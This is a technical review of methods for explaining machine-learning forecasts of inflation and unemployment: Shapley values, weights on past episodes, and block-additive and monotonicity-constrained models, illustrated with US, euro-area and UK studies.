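All four machine-learning models beat the linear ones, and most of the gain came after the financial crisis. In the 1990s, gradient boosting's error was 0.460, compared with 0.472 for the autoregression. The advantage over ridge regression is statistically clear, but the advantage over the autoregression is less certain, because the random forest was not significantly better once Buckmann and Joseph allowed for the overlap between consecutive one-year forecasts.

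In the second step, they compared each indicator's values with its Shapley values to see what relation the models had learned. Large falls in share prices predicted large rises in unemployment, but large gains in share prices predicted only small falls. A moderate rise in unemployment predicted a further rise more strongly than a very large rise did, partly because very large rises tended to come in recessions. Ridge regression, which is linear, did not capture these patterns.

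Permutation importance sometimes ranked the indicators differently from Shapley values. In the random forest, for example, it gave the Treasury bill rate more importance. The two rankings became more similar when Buckmann and Joseph measured how much shuffling changed the forecasts instead of how much it raised the errors. An indicator can change the forecasts a lot without making them more accurate.

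The four machine-learning models produced very similar shapes, which Buckmann and Joseph took as a sign that the shapes were real. This similarity is reasonable evidence that the shapes did not come from a quirk of one algorithm, but weaker evidence that they did not come from a quirk of the data. In Agyekum's study of Canadian inflation, for example, Shapley values suggest that unemployment holds inflation down much more strongly once it exceeds about 10%. A random forest and a boosted-tree model gave very similar results on this, but unemployment was that high only for a few months in 2020, and both models had trained on those months. Agyekum advises against drawing policy conclusions from the result.

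### Testing the contributions

An indicator can have large Shapley values in a model that is wrong about it. Joseph had earlier proposed a test for this, the Shapley regression, in *From interpretability to inference* (2019). It is an ordinary regression of the actual outcome on the indicators' Shapley values:

yₜ = β₀ + Σ βₖ φₖ(xₜ) + εₜ

Here φₖ(xₜ) is the contribution of indicator k to the forecast for month t. If βₖ is 1, the contributions were the right size on average. If it is above 1, they were too small, and if it is between 0 and 1, they were too large. The test is only for whether βₖ is greater than zero, because each Shapley value already has a sign, and a negative βₖ means the contributions had the wrong sign.

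The table shows the results for gradient boosting. An indicator's share is its average share of all contributions, ignoring their signs. The direction comes from a simple regression of the outcome on the indicator.

| Indicator | Share | Unemployment a year after a rise in the indicator | β | Significant at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 21.7% | Lower | 1.1 | Yes |
| S&P 500 | 19.1% | Lower | 0.9 | Yes |
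| Consumption | 17.7% | Lower | 1.1 | Yes |
| Past change in unemployment | 17.5% | Higher | 1.4 | Yes |
| Business loans | 6.6% | Lower | 3.1 | Yes |
| Treasury bill rate | 6.2% | Lower | 4.3 | Yes |
| Personal income | 4.0% | Higher | −0.4 | No |
| Oil price | 3.5% | Lower | 0.3 | No |
| Consumer prices | 2.1% | Higher | 0.3 | No |
| Money supply | 1.6% | Lower | −8.5 | No |

The four largest indicators account for three-quarters of the contributions, and their coefficients are fairly close to 1. The money supply pushed the forecast in the wrong direction, so staff might drop it.

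The row for the Treasury bill rate shows why the table is not a guide to policy. The bill rate closely follows the Federal Reserve's policy rate, and a rise in it is associated with lower unemployment a year later, not higher. As with the price puzzle, the Fed was probably responding to a strong economy. The test confirms that the association held up in new data, and an official who saw it in a regression table with three stars beside it could easily mistake it for an effect of the rate.

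### Simulating a missing indicator

The formula requires the model's prediction when some inputs are missing, but most models cannot run without a value for every input, so staff have to fill the gaps. When indicators move together, the result can depend heavily on how staff fill them.

The survey of managers discussed earlier has a correlation of 0.9 with firms' wage costs. Suppose a model forecasts inflation from wage costs alone, adding one point for each standard deviation, and that both indicators are one standard deviation above average. When the marginal method leaves out an indicator, it replaces the missing value with values drawn from that indicator's whole history, regardless of the other indicators' values. It attributes the full point to wage costs and nothing to the survey, which the model doesn't use.

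The conditional method fills in missing indicators with values that are likely given the known ones. If only the survey is known, wage costs are probably 0.9 standard deviations above average, so adding the survey first raises the prediction by 0.9 points. Adding it after wage costs does not change the prediction. The survey's Shapley value is therefore 0.45 and that of wage costs 0.55, even though the survey has no effect on the model's output.

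Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum made this objection to the conditional method in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a similar example. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but they suggested treating the inputs as independent to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the marginal method. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

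The marginal method runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the out-of-distribution problem. If wage costs and the survey are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Setting wage costs two standard deviations above average and the survey at its average creates a gap of 2, more than four times that size. A network's prediction for such a month is an extrapolation, and its accuracy on real months is no evidence that the extrapolation makes sense.

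*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the common compromise of using the marginal method to explain the model and the conditional method to explore relations in the data. An analyst should use the marginal method to find out why the forecast moved, but may prefer the conditional method to find out which data releases contain news about inflation.

Neither method estimates the effect of an intervention in the economy. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the marginal method has a causal interpretation, but only for changes to the numbers fed into the model. The marginal method also reproduces any distortion in the model. If ridge regression has given the survey a coefficient of 0.225, as in the earlier example, the method will assign the survey a contribution of 0.225 even though it has no effect on inflation.

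Buckmann and Joseph recalculated the Shapley values of their tree models with a version of the algorithm that accounts for correlations between indicators, and the values barely changed. But their ten indicators came from different parts of the economy. The choice of algorithm probably matters more in a data set with a dozen overlapping measures of employment.

### Approximation and the reference value

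An exact calculation needs predictions for 1,024 sets of inputs when there are ten inputs, and about 5 × 10³⁶ when there are 122, so software approximates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression. For tree models, Tree SHAP is much faster because it uses the structure of the trees.

Buckmann and Joseph found that the approximation error was small, with 50 sampled sets of inputs enough for gradient boosting and 100 for support vector regression. Tree SHAP took under two seconds for all 359 months, and Kernel SHAP took about 70 seconds with their usual settings. These results are reassuring for a model with ten inputs, where 100 sets are about a tenth of the total, but they are weaker evidence for a model with more than a hundred inputs.

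Randomness in training caused more trouble. Across ten retrainings of the gradient boosting model with different random starting points, each indicator's overall share stayed about the same, but its Shapley value for a single month could vary substantially. This matters because a committee cares most about the latest month. Averaging the models makes both the explanation and the forecast more stable.

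The choice of reference value affects the explanation even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose the labour market in the two-driver example has been tight for several years, and staff decide to treat that as normal. The reference value rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, the energy shock is assigned 1.6 points, and the labour market is assigned nothing because it is at its normal level. The forecast is still 4.0%, but energy now accounts for all of the excess inflation instead of slightly more than half.

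Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral starting point, such as a black image for a network that recognises photographs, but economic data have no equivalent. The average of the past 50 years includes the inflation of the 1970s, and the average of the 2010s includes unusually low interest rates. Buckmann and Joseph advise choosing reference data that represent the whole period, or a particular group if the analyst wants to compare against it. A committee should at least know which period the staff chose, because it can't interpret a statement such as "energy added 1.6 points" without that information.

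### Too many indicators to explain

Shapley values describe a model accurately, so a complicated model gets a complicated explanation. Buckmann and Joseph repeated their exercise with 97 indicators instead of ten. The random forest's error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, and gradient boosting's rose from 0.56 to 0.58. In the three best models, the ten most important indicators accounted for only 32–41% of the Shapley values. To reach 80%, an analyst would have to list 39 to 53 indicators. The models also differed more in which indicators mattered, and the shapes of the relationships they had learned no longer matched.

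They concluded that a small set of indicators chosen by experts gives the best trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But an ordinary linear regression on three factors condensed from the 97 indicators had an error of 0.54, slightly better than gradient boosting with the ten hand-picked indicators.

*A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) builds on that result. An analyst can use a linear model with three factors that are hard to interpret, or a nonlinear model with ten indicators picked partly by judgement. The two models forecast about equally well but lead to different explanations, so the interpretation "is… a choice". Goulet Coulombe thinks the main difficulty in macroeconomics is that analysts have more than 100 closely related series and far fewer underlying shocks, and that nonlinearity is a lesser problem. If he is right, better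 explanation software will not help much, because it would still have to divide the credit among series that move together.

### Shapley values for groups of indicators

Analysts can shorten the explanation by treating a whole group of indicators, such as those for the labour market, as a single player in the game and switching them on or off together. Nine groups give only 512 sets to run, so an exact calculation is easy. Grouping also avoids running the model with high vacancies alongside low employment, and analysts needn't divide credit between close substitutes in the same group.

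Grouping can also change which driver appears most important. Suppose that in the two-driver example the model treats the labour market as tight only if both vacancies and wage growth are high. If the two are grouped, the labour market gets 0.9 points and energy gets 1.1. If they are separate players, the shared point is split equally among three inputs. Energy then gets 0.93, and vacancies and wage growth get 0.53 each, or 1.07 together. The labour market now appears to be the larger driver, although the model and data are unchanged.

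*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) is the most thorough recent application to inflation. Montes-Galdón, an ECB economist, trained neural networks to estimate trend inflation in the United States, the part of inflation that persists after short-lived price swings fade. The networks use 122 monthly indicators from February 1970 to December 2025. He sorted the indicators into nine groups and calculated exact Shapley values, using each indicator's median as its normal level.

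He estimated one version of the trend that best fits current inflation and another that best predicts inflation over the next year. He used two network designs, one that processes each month's indicators separately and one that averages them with those of recent months when conditions were similar. For the trend that fits current inflation, employment was the largest contributor to the rise after the pandemic under both designs, accounting for 41% of it in one and 52% in the other.

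They disagreed about the forward-looking trend, which matters more to a central bank. The table shows the main contributions, in percentage points, to the trend's rise from January 2019 to its peak in March 2021.

| Group | Network that reads each month separately | Network that averages over recent months |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
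| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Total rise | 4.91 | 5.56 |

The first network suggests an overheating economy, and the second mainly a monetary expansion. Montes-Galdón traced the difference to the spring of 2020, when the money supply and bank lending surged within a few months. The second network keeps that surge among its inputs for longer. When he limited its money and credit data to the current month, their contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points. Neither network forecast inflation significantly better than the other, so he treats the disagreement as uncertainty about the model.

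The choice of normal levels mattered less. Replacing the medians with 2010–19 averages changed no group's contribution to the rise by more than 0.52 points. That is small compared with the rise of about five points, but larger than the entire contribution of some groups, including housing in several of his estimates.

Large contributions can also cancel out. Over the 2010s, the trends changed by less than two points, although housing subtracted between 4.9 and 8.5 points, depending on the estimate, and the other groups together added a similar amount. A committee that saw only the housing bar might infer a large effect on inflation in a decade when the trends changed little.

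Group Shapley values can also divide an improvement in forecast accuracy among the inputs. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts of British inflation that use the individual prices behind the official index, summarised as the share of prices that changed and the distribution of the changes. These data improved the forecasts only after 2020. The improvement came from the typical size of price changes, the unusually large and small ones, and the calendar month, while the share of prices that changed contributed almost nothing. A statistics office can use these results to decide which summaries to produce, but they don't explain why any particular forecast was high.

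Readers may interpret groups with economic names in ways that the calculation cannot support. Montes-Galdón describes his results as "merely statistical attributions". His employment group contains payrolls, vacancies and unemployment claims, which change both when firms want more workers and when fewer people want to work. A rate rise is much more appropriate in the first case. His price group includes average hourly earnings, so any inflation attributed to wages counts towards prices rather than the labour market.

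## Tracing a forecast to past episodes

Dividing a forecast among its indicators becomes less useful as the indicators multiply. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) divide it among past periods instead in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*. They show that most forecasting models, including neural networks and tree ensembles, predict inflation with a weighted sum of past inflation rates, giving each period a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the present. Staff could then tell a committee, for example, that a 5% forecast comes mainly from 1974 and 1979, and members could debate whether those years are a good guide.

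### A ridge forecast as a sum over past periods

Suppose a ridge regression forecasts inflation from one indicator, price pressure, using data from only three past periods: a slump, an ordinary period and a boom. All figures are relative to their averages. The regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of 2 times the squared coefficient. Price pressure is now 2.5.

The ordinary calculation estimates a coefficient and multiplies it by current price pressure. If xᵢ is price pressure and yᵢ is inflation in past period i,

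coefficient = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 2) = 6 / (8 + 2) = 0.6

forecast = 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5

Rearranging the same terms gives each past inflation rate a weight:

forecast = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = 2.5xᵢ / 10

| Past period | Price pressure | Inflation | Weight | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary period | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boom | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to the same forecast of 1.5.

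With many indicators, the rearrangement needs matrices. Let X be a table with a row for each past period and a column for each indicator, y the list of past inflation rates, x the row of current indicators, λ the penalty and I the identity matrix. X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The ridge coefficients are (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

(X′X + λI)X′ = X′(XX′ + λI)

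because both sides equal X′XX′ + λX′. Multiplying by the two inverses gives (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′ = X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹, so

forecast = x(X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y = xX′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹y = wy

The weights are w = xX′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹. The first part, xX′, multiplies each indicator's current value by its value in a past period and adds up the products. The result is large when both periods are far from average in the same direction. The second part, (XX′ + λI)⁻¹, adjusts for past periods that resemble each other, so that ten nearly identical quarters don't count ten times over.

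The same rearrangement works for least squares without a penalty. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) shows that least squares in effect measures similarity after removing the correlations between indicators, so two near-copies of the same series don't count twice.

### What a negative weight means

The slump has a negative weight because its price pressure was the opposite of today's. Multiplying its below-average inflation by −0.5 raises the forecast by half a point. The calculation assumes that high price pressure raises inflation by as much as low price pressure lowers it. A third of the forecast depends on this assumption, although inflation was no lower in the slump than in the ordinary period.

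Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the negative weights a "short position", after the practice of betting on a fall in a share price. Negative weights let a model learn about booms from slumps, which helps when data are scarce. But the researchers warn about episodes such as 2008, when inflation plunged after an oil shock and a sharp contraction. A model that reverses this episode could forecast extremely high inflation whenever the economy accelerates.

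A period's contribution differs from the effect of deleting the period. Subtracting the slump's contribution would lower the forecast to 1.0. If an economist instead deleted the slump from the data and re-estimated the regression, leaving the averages unchanged, the coefficient would be 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67 and the forecast would rise to 1.67.

### Weights for forests, boosted trees and neural networks

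A random forest's weights come from how its trees average the past months in a leaf. If the current month falls in a leaf with five past months, each of them has a weight of one-fifth in that tree, and all other past months have a weight of zero. The forest averages these weights over its trees, so a past month that shares a five-month leaf with the current month in 100 of 500 trees has a weight of 0.04. The weights are never negative and always add up to one.

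The weights on past cases also give a range of outcomes. For example, the forecast probability of inflation above 4% is the total weight of the past months that had inflation above 4%. A quantile regression forest works this way. A forest often spreads small weights over many cases, which makes the cases hard to discuss. In *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, Koster and Krüger (2024) keep only the largest few weights and rescale them to add up to one. When they forecast a person's income, the full forest used 171 past cases and the simplified one used five.

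The weights are harder to track for boosted trees, because each tree predicts the errors that the previous trees left. The error for a past month is its actual inflation minus the earlier trees' prediction, which is a weighted sum of inflation rates. An algorithm by Geertsema and Lu goes through the trees in order and adds up the weights. Some weights can be negative, but in practice these are tiny.

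A neural network usually ends with a weighted sum of its last hidden units, which is a linear regression on indicators the network has constructed. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues run a ridge regression on those units and choose the penalty that best reproduces the network's forecasts. The match is always better than 99%, and the calculation takes less than two seconds. The resulting weights on past observations are therefore close approximations for a neural network, whereas they are exact for ridge regression and tree ensembles.

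For trees and networks, the weights are calculated with the leaves or hidden units held fixed, even though training chose them using the same inflation data. If a statistics office revised inflation for 1979, retraining could also change the leaves, so the 1979 weight would not be enough to predict the full change in the forecast.

### Which decades the models used in 2021 and 2022

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of US consumer price inflation one quarter ahead, from the start of 2020 to the start of 2024. They trained the models on data from 1961 to 2019, so no forecast could use the pandemic as a precedent.

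Besides the usual models, they included two less familiar ones. Kernel ridge regression replaces the products in xX′ with another measure of similarity, such as one that falls towards zero as two periods become less alike. The Hemisphere Neural Network builds in a Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and spare capacity in the economy.

In 2021, economists disagreed about whether high inflation would soon pass, and so did the models. The table shows where their weights were largest.

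| Model | Forecast for early 2021 | Forecast for the peak, 2022 Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | The 2010s | Little emphasis on the 1970s |
| Boosted trees | Recent decades, or no clear emphasis | Both 1970s surges, especially 1973 Q3 and 1978 Q4 |
| Neural network | No clear emphasis | Both 1970s surges, especially 1973 Q3 and 1978 Q4 |
| Hemisphere network | The late 1970s, especially 1979 Q2, and the years after 2009 | Both 1970s surges, especially 1974 Q2 and 1980 Q1 |
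| Kernel ridge regression | 1974–86 | Both 1970s surges, especially 1975 Q2 and 1980 Q3 |

Inflation was 4% in the first quarter of 2021. Ridge regression predicted about 2%, because it gave most weight to a decade of low inflation. Kernel ridge regression predicted inflation that was too high, because it gave weight to both surges of the 1970s.

In the detailed results, the boosted trees forecast inflation near 3.6%, the average for 1961–2019, with weights spread fairly evenly over the whole period. But in a policy brief, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel describe a forecast only modestly above 2%, with more weight on the previous 30 years. In both accounts, the 1970s had no special influence, which explains why the model did not forecast unusually high inflation.

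For the second quarter of 2021, the Hemisphere network gave high weights to both 1970s surges and correctly forecast 5%. The plain neural network gave the 1970s almost no weight and relied on the mid-1980s, early 2009, early 2015 and the pre-pandemic expansion. Its forecast was 7.5 percentage points too low. Its forecasts for the quarters just before and after were reasonable, so staff who saw these weights in advance would have had good reason to question its second-quarter forecast.

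Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that an analyst with this information would have known by mid-2021 that there was quantitative support for expecting high inflation. That is easier to say in hindsight, because at the time she would have had several conflicting sets of weights, and the Hemisphere network had just forecast badly in 2020. From 2021 to early 2024, the network's typical error was 10% smaller than that of an autoregression with four lags, and the boosted trees' error was 1% smaller. With 2020 included, the network's error was 36% larger than the autoregression's, while the boosted trees' was 20% smaller.

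### Measuring how a forecast uses history

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues propose summary measures that treat the weights like an investor's portfolio. Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight that falls on the top 5% of quarters. The short position is the sum of the negative weights, and leverage is the sum of all the weights. Turnover is the sum of the changes in the weights from one forecast to the next. The table gives the first three for the forecast of 2020 Q3, and turnover for the whole test period.

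| Measure | Random forest | Neural network | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 51% | 35% | 16% |
| Short position | 0 | −0.13 | −18.78 |
| Leverage | 1.00 | 3.18 | 1.00 |
| Turnover | 10 | 16 | 265 |

A forecast that used average inflation would have a concentration of 5%, a leverage of 1 and no short position. The factor model has only 12 coefficients and a constant, so staff could write it on one line. But its negative weights added up to −18.8 and its positive ones to 19.8, so the forecast was a small difference between two large sums. Over 2020–24, its typical error was more than four times that of the autoregression.

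In forecasting inflation for 2020 Q3, after output collapsed that spring, every model gave heavy weight to the 2008 financial crisis. All the forecasts were below the actual 4.5%, and some were as low as −5%. The neural network gave more than 20% of a full weight to the first quarter of 2009 alone. Ridge regression and the Hemisphere network also gave large negative weights to the late 1970s, as if that period were the opposite of 2020. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst could have brought both forecasts out of deflation by removing these implausible contributions by hand. As in the slump example, this is a judgemental adjustment, and re-estimating the model without the 1970s could give a different answer.

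A forecast that puts most of its weight on a few past quarters can also be accurate. The boosted trees accurately forecast the fall in inflation in the second quarter of 2020, mainly from three quarters: 2008 Q4, 2009 Q1 and 2015 Q1. Oil prices had roughly halved in the six months before 2015 Q1, which is a more likely reason for that quarter's low US inflation than Europe's sovereign debt crisis, to which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues link it. Economists still have to work out what the heavily weighted quarters had in common.

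### Recessions, housing and policy effects

In forecasts of US output during the financial crisis, the neural network gave weight to every earlier recession, especially that of 1974. Its leverage of about 1.3 for the end of 2008 amplified the forecast. Only the neural network and the factor model forecast a clear contraction. The factor model then overshot in the recovery, forecasting growth above 6% for the end of 2009, largely by giving negative weight to the recessions of the early 1980s.

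The analogies were less helpful after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates rapidly in 2022. The random forest and the neural network gave heavy weight to the financial crisis and to earlier periods of rapid rate rises, and forecast a contraction in early 2023 that did not happen. In 2024 they forecast a mild contraction for the first quarter of 2025, again using the financial crisis and the recessions of the early 1980s and 1990s. Output did shrink slightly that quarter, but mainly because firms rushed to import goods before new tariffs.

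*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) adds simple linear terms to boosted trees and splits each past quarter's weight in the forecast into a linear part and a tree part. For US housing starts in September 2022, when mortgage rates had roughly doubled in under a year, the year to mid-2022 had the most weight, followed by 1981, when mortgage rates approached 18%. The housing crash of 2007–08 had almost no weight. This makes economic sense because bad loans caused that crash, while higher borrowing costs caused the 2022 slowdown. The quarters around 1983 had negative weights because housing starts rebounded by about 60% as interest rates fell.

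The method also works on estimates of a policy's effects. Economists often estimate the effect of a surprise rate change with local projections, which are regressions of later outcomes on the surprise and some control variables. *Opening the Black Box of Local Projections* (Goulet Coulombe and Klieber, 2025) splits such estimates into contributions from past episodes. One well-known series of US monetary surprises gives the expected fall in inflation after a tightening, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the 1970s, when the Fed loosened policy under political pressure from President Nixon, and little of it comes from actual tightenings.

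In a study of government spending in recessions, the largest tenth of the weights made up 66% of the total weight, and almost all of the estimate came from the Second World War. The surprises may well be genuine, but an official in 2026 has to decide whether a loosening in the 1970s is a useful guide to a tightening today.

### Why macroeconomic data suit the method

In March 2026, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) presented the method at the ECB with data on 245 US variables, which became 1,732 predictors once past values and moving averages were added. A ridge regression on these data has 1,732 coefficients but at most 252 weights, one for each quarter. Because the quarters are in order, staff can plot the weights over time and smooth them over a year to see whole episodes. Economists also know a lot about 1979 that is not in the data set. A doctor would learn very little from a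 list of weights on the 65,395 patients in the joint-replacement study.

Short samples also limit the method, because they contain few episodes of high inflation. The weights do not yet have confidence bands, so staff cannot say whether a weight of 0.10 on 1979 is reliably larger than one of 0.05 on 1990. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list these bands as future work.

### When nothing in the past resembles the present

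Suppose price pressure in the three-period example rises to 10, five times its level in the boom. The ridge weights become −2, 0 and 2, and the forecast is 6, three times inflation in the boom. A decision tree that separates the boom from the other two periods forecasts 2, the same as for a pressure of 2.5. Kernel ridge regression with a similarity score that falls with distance gives all three periods a weight near zero and forecasts average inflation. The forecasts differ because each model has its own rule for cases outside the range of the data, and the data cannot show which rule is right.

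A forest's weights add up to one however unusual the present is, so they show which past months are closest but not whether any of them is close. In the forecast for 2020 Q3, the forest's concentration of 51% could easily have been mistaken for a strong match with 2008. Large leverage or a large short position is a better sign that the present is unusual, but only in models that allow them.

### Similarity in the model and in the economy

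Which past episodes count as similar depends on the indicators and the model. One common model predicts recessions from only the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates. Every past recession contributes about equally to its forecasts, because the model can distinguish them only by that gap.

In ridge regression, the weights on past observations depend on the indicators and the penalty but not on the outcome. With the same data and penalty, a quarter in 1979 has the same weight in a forecast of output as in a forecast of inflation, even if that quarter resembles the current one only in ways that matter for inflation. Trees and networks adapt their measure of similarity to the outcome they predict, but the measure they learn can be wrong.

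This can affect a decision, as in the earlier example of two networks that explained the euro area's 2022 inflation equally well. Suppose energy prices are now two-thirds as far above normal as in 2022, and demand is normal. The year 2022 then has a weight of two-thirds in the network that relies on energy prices and zero in the one that relies on demand, so only the first treats it as a precedent. To understand this difference, staff also need to know which indicators made 2022 look like the present, and to choose between the networks they need evidence on what caused inflation in 2022.

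## Building economic structure into the model

Shapley values and weights on past episodes explain a model after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should instead make important decisions with models they can read from the start. Buckmann and Potjagailo quote her claim that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace it. In the earlier inflation example, the Shapley value of the tight labour market likewise did not show how far the forecast would fall without it.

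In a 2020 study that Buckmann and Potjagailo cite, data scientists often misunderstood explanations based on Shapley values. They used additive models, a simple, readable kind of model, more accurately and with less mental effort.

The usual objection to Rudin is that readable models may forecast worse. Outside economics, random forests and boosted trees often predict better than additive models. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least on tabular data such as economic data. Buckmann and Potjagailo think the question is still open for economic forecasting. Economic samples are short and indicators move together, so a restriction that stops a model from fitting noise may improve its forecasts.

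### Models that add up

An additive model learns a separate curve for each indicator and adds up the results:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

A linear regression is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. In an additive model, a fall in unemployment can have a larger effect when unemployment is already low. But its effect cannot depend on energy prices, because each curve has only one input.

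This is why an additive model needs no separate Shapley calculation. If staff fill in missing inputs with values from their history, adding input j to any set of other inputs changes the forecast by

fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ

The change is the same whichever inputs came before it, so averaging over all the orders does not alter it. Staff can read the contribution directly from the curve.

The inflation example shows the drawback of this simplicity. Suppose the black-box model is exactly right, and an economist fits an additive model by least squares to equal numbers of months of each kind.

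| Energy shock | Tight labour market | True inflation | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0% | 1.75% |
| Yes | No | 2.6% | 2.85% |
| No | Yes | 2.4% | 2.65% |
| Yes | Yes | 4.0% | 3.75% |

The additive model adds 1.1 points for the energy shock and 0.9 for the tight labour market, the same as the black box's Shapley values. Its contributions are easier to use because returning the labour market to normal lowers its forecast by exactly 0.9 points. But during an energy shock, the same change would actually lower inflation by 1.4 points, and the model's forecast is off by a quarter of a point in every row. If months with both drivers are rare, as they usually are, the error is largest in those months.

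### One block for each driver

An additive model with 122 indicators has 122 curves, which is no easier for a committee to absorb than 122 Shapley values. A block-additive model sorts the indicators into a few groups and learns one function for each group:

F(x) = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + … + fₚ(block p)

Each block's function can be a neural network or a set of decision trees. Indicators can interact within a block but not across blocks, so the forecast is the sum of a few block contributions. Staff need Shapley values only if they want to divide a block's contribution among its indicators.

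By choosing the blocks, the economist also chooses which interactions the model can capture. If she puts energy prices and the labour market in one block, the model can reproduce the 4.0% in the table, but it gives a single contribution for both. Separating them gives two contributions and a worse forecast.

Evidence is mixed on how much interactions across blocks matter. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a study of US Treasury bond returns by Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni, in which a network with separate parts for groups of variables forecast at least as well as an unrestricted one. The nonlinear relations that mattered were mostly within groups. Montes-Galdón let all 122 indicators interact in his networks for trend inflation. In the simpler of his two designs, interactions between groups made up 11–28% of the size of most groups' contributions. A block-additive model cannot include these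 interactions, but he did not test whether leaving them out would make the forecasts worse.

### A network with four parts

The Hemisphere Neural Network, which forecast US inflation well in 2021, is a block-additive model. Its structure comes from the Phillips curve, which Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, writes for next quarter's inflation as

πₜ₊₁ = θₜEₜ + γₜgₜ + ζₜcₜ + error

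Here E is expected inflation, g is the output gap (how far the economy is running above its normal capacity) and c is commodity prices. The coefficients θ, γ and ζ can change over time. Economists cannot observe expectations or the output gap directly, so they usually use substitutes, such as a survey or the gap between unemployment and its trend.

Goulet Coulombe's neural network has four parts, each of which constructs one number, and the forecast is their sum. The first part uses only the date and represents slow-moving long-run expectations. The second uses surveys of forecasters and households, along with past inflation and other prices, and represents short-run expectations. The third uses data on jobs, industrial production and national accounts, and the fourth uses oil, gas and metal prices.

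The network has over two million parameters, so nobody can follow what happens inside each part. Only the final sum of the parts' contributions is readable, but that is enough to trace a forecasting error to one part. In 2020 the network forecast far too much disinflation, and the whole error came from the activity part. A committee could have reasoned that a government-ordered shutdown differs from an ordinary slump and discounted that part's contribution.

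Trained on data up to 2019, the network forecast annualised inflation above 4.5% from the end of 2020. Short-run expectations and real activity pushed the forecast up. Real activity also mattered much more throughout the sample than in a conventional Phillips curve that uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the output gap. When Goulet Coulombe replaced the activity data with that estimate, the contribution of activity in the network was much closer to the conventional one. Most of the difference therefore comes from the richer data and how the network combines them.

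The network estimates how much activity adds to inflation, which is the slope γ times the gap g, but it cannot separate the two. A contribution of 0.9 points could come from a gap of 3% and a slope of 0.3, or from a gap of 1.5% and a slope of 0.6. The slope matters for policy because it measures how much inflation falls when the gap falls by one percentage point. Goulet Coulombe separates the two in another version by assuming that the slope depends only on the date. If inflation responds more strongly when the economy overheats, this version estimates a larger gap instead of a steeper slope.

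The label "real activity" also covers more than demand. The network relied heavily on an index of job vacancies, which was at a record high in early 2022. Goulet Coulombe points out that many Americans had left the workforce by then. Part of the rise in vacancies may therefore reflect a smaller supply of workers.

### Separating demand from supply

Bank of England economists faced the same problem when they applied the method to Britain. *Dissecting UK service inflation via a neural network Phillips curve* (2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, traced much of the rise in services inflation to goods prices, input costs, wages and expectations. A later post, *Boosted inflation* (2025), acknowledged that blocks alone may not identify causes when demand and supply jointly drive inflation and activity.

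Their solution was to fix the direction of some relations in advance. A monotonicity constraint requires that a forecast never falls, or never rises, when one input increases and the others stay the same. For an increasing constraint on input i,

f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …) ≥ f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …) whenever xᵢ ≥ xᵢ′

A decreasing constraint reverses the first inequality. In a decision tree, the algorithm discards any split that would break the rule.

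*Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025) applies such constraints to monthly British inflation from 1988 to 2024. The model has 54 indicators in five blocks: global demand, domestic demand, global supply, domestic supply, and a trend that includes inflation expectations and wages. Many activity indicators appear in both a demand block and a supply block, with opposite signs. The table gives some examples.

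| Indicator | Effect on forecast in a demand block | Effect on forecast in a supply block |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, retail sales | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Vacancies per unemployed person, relative to trend | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Unemployment, relative to trend | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Commodity prices, supply-chain pressure | Not included | Raises it |

The model starts from the Bank's 2% target and adds one small tree per block in each round, in random order. According to the model, global supply problems drove the 2021–22 surge and then spread to domestic food and goods prices. Demand contributed from 2021 to mid-2023, mainly through a tight labour market, and the trend rose later as households came to expect higher inflation. The model leaves part of the inflation in 2022 and early 2023 unexplained.

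A monotonicity constraint resembles the rule that Battistini and Trebbi used to separate demand and supply shocks in the euro area. Their rule applies to unexpected movements in two variables and produces a series of shocks. The constraint instead applies to the relation between each indicator and the forecast, at every value of the indicator, and Buckmann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify structural shocks.

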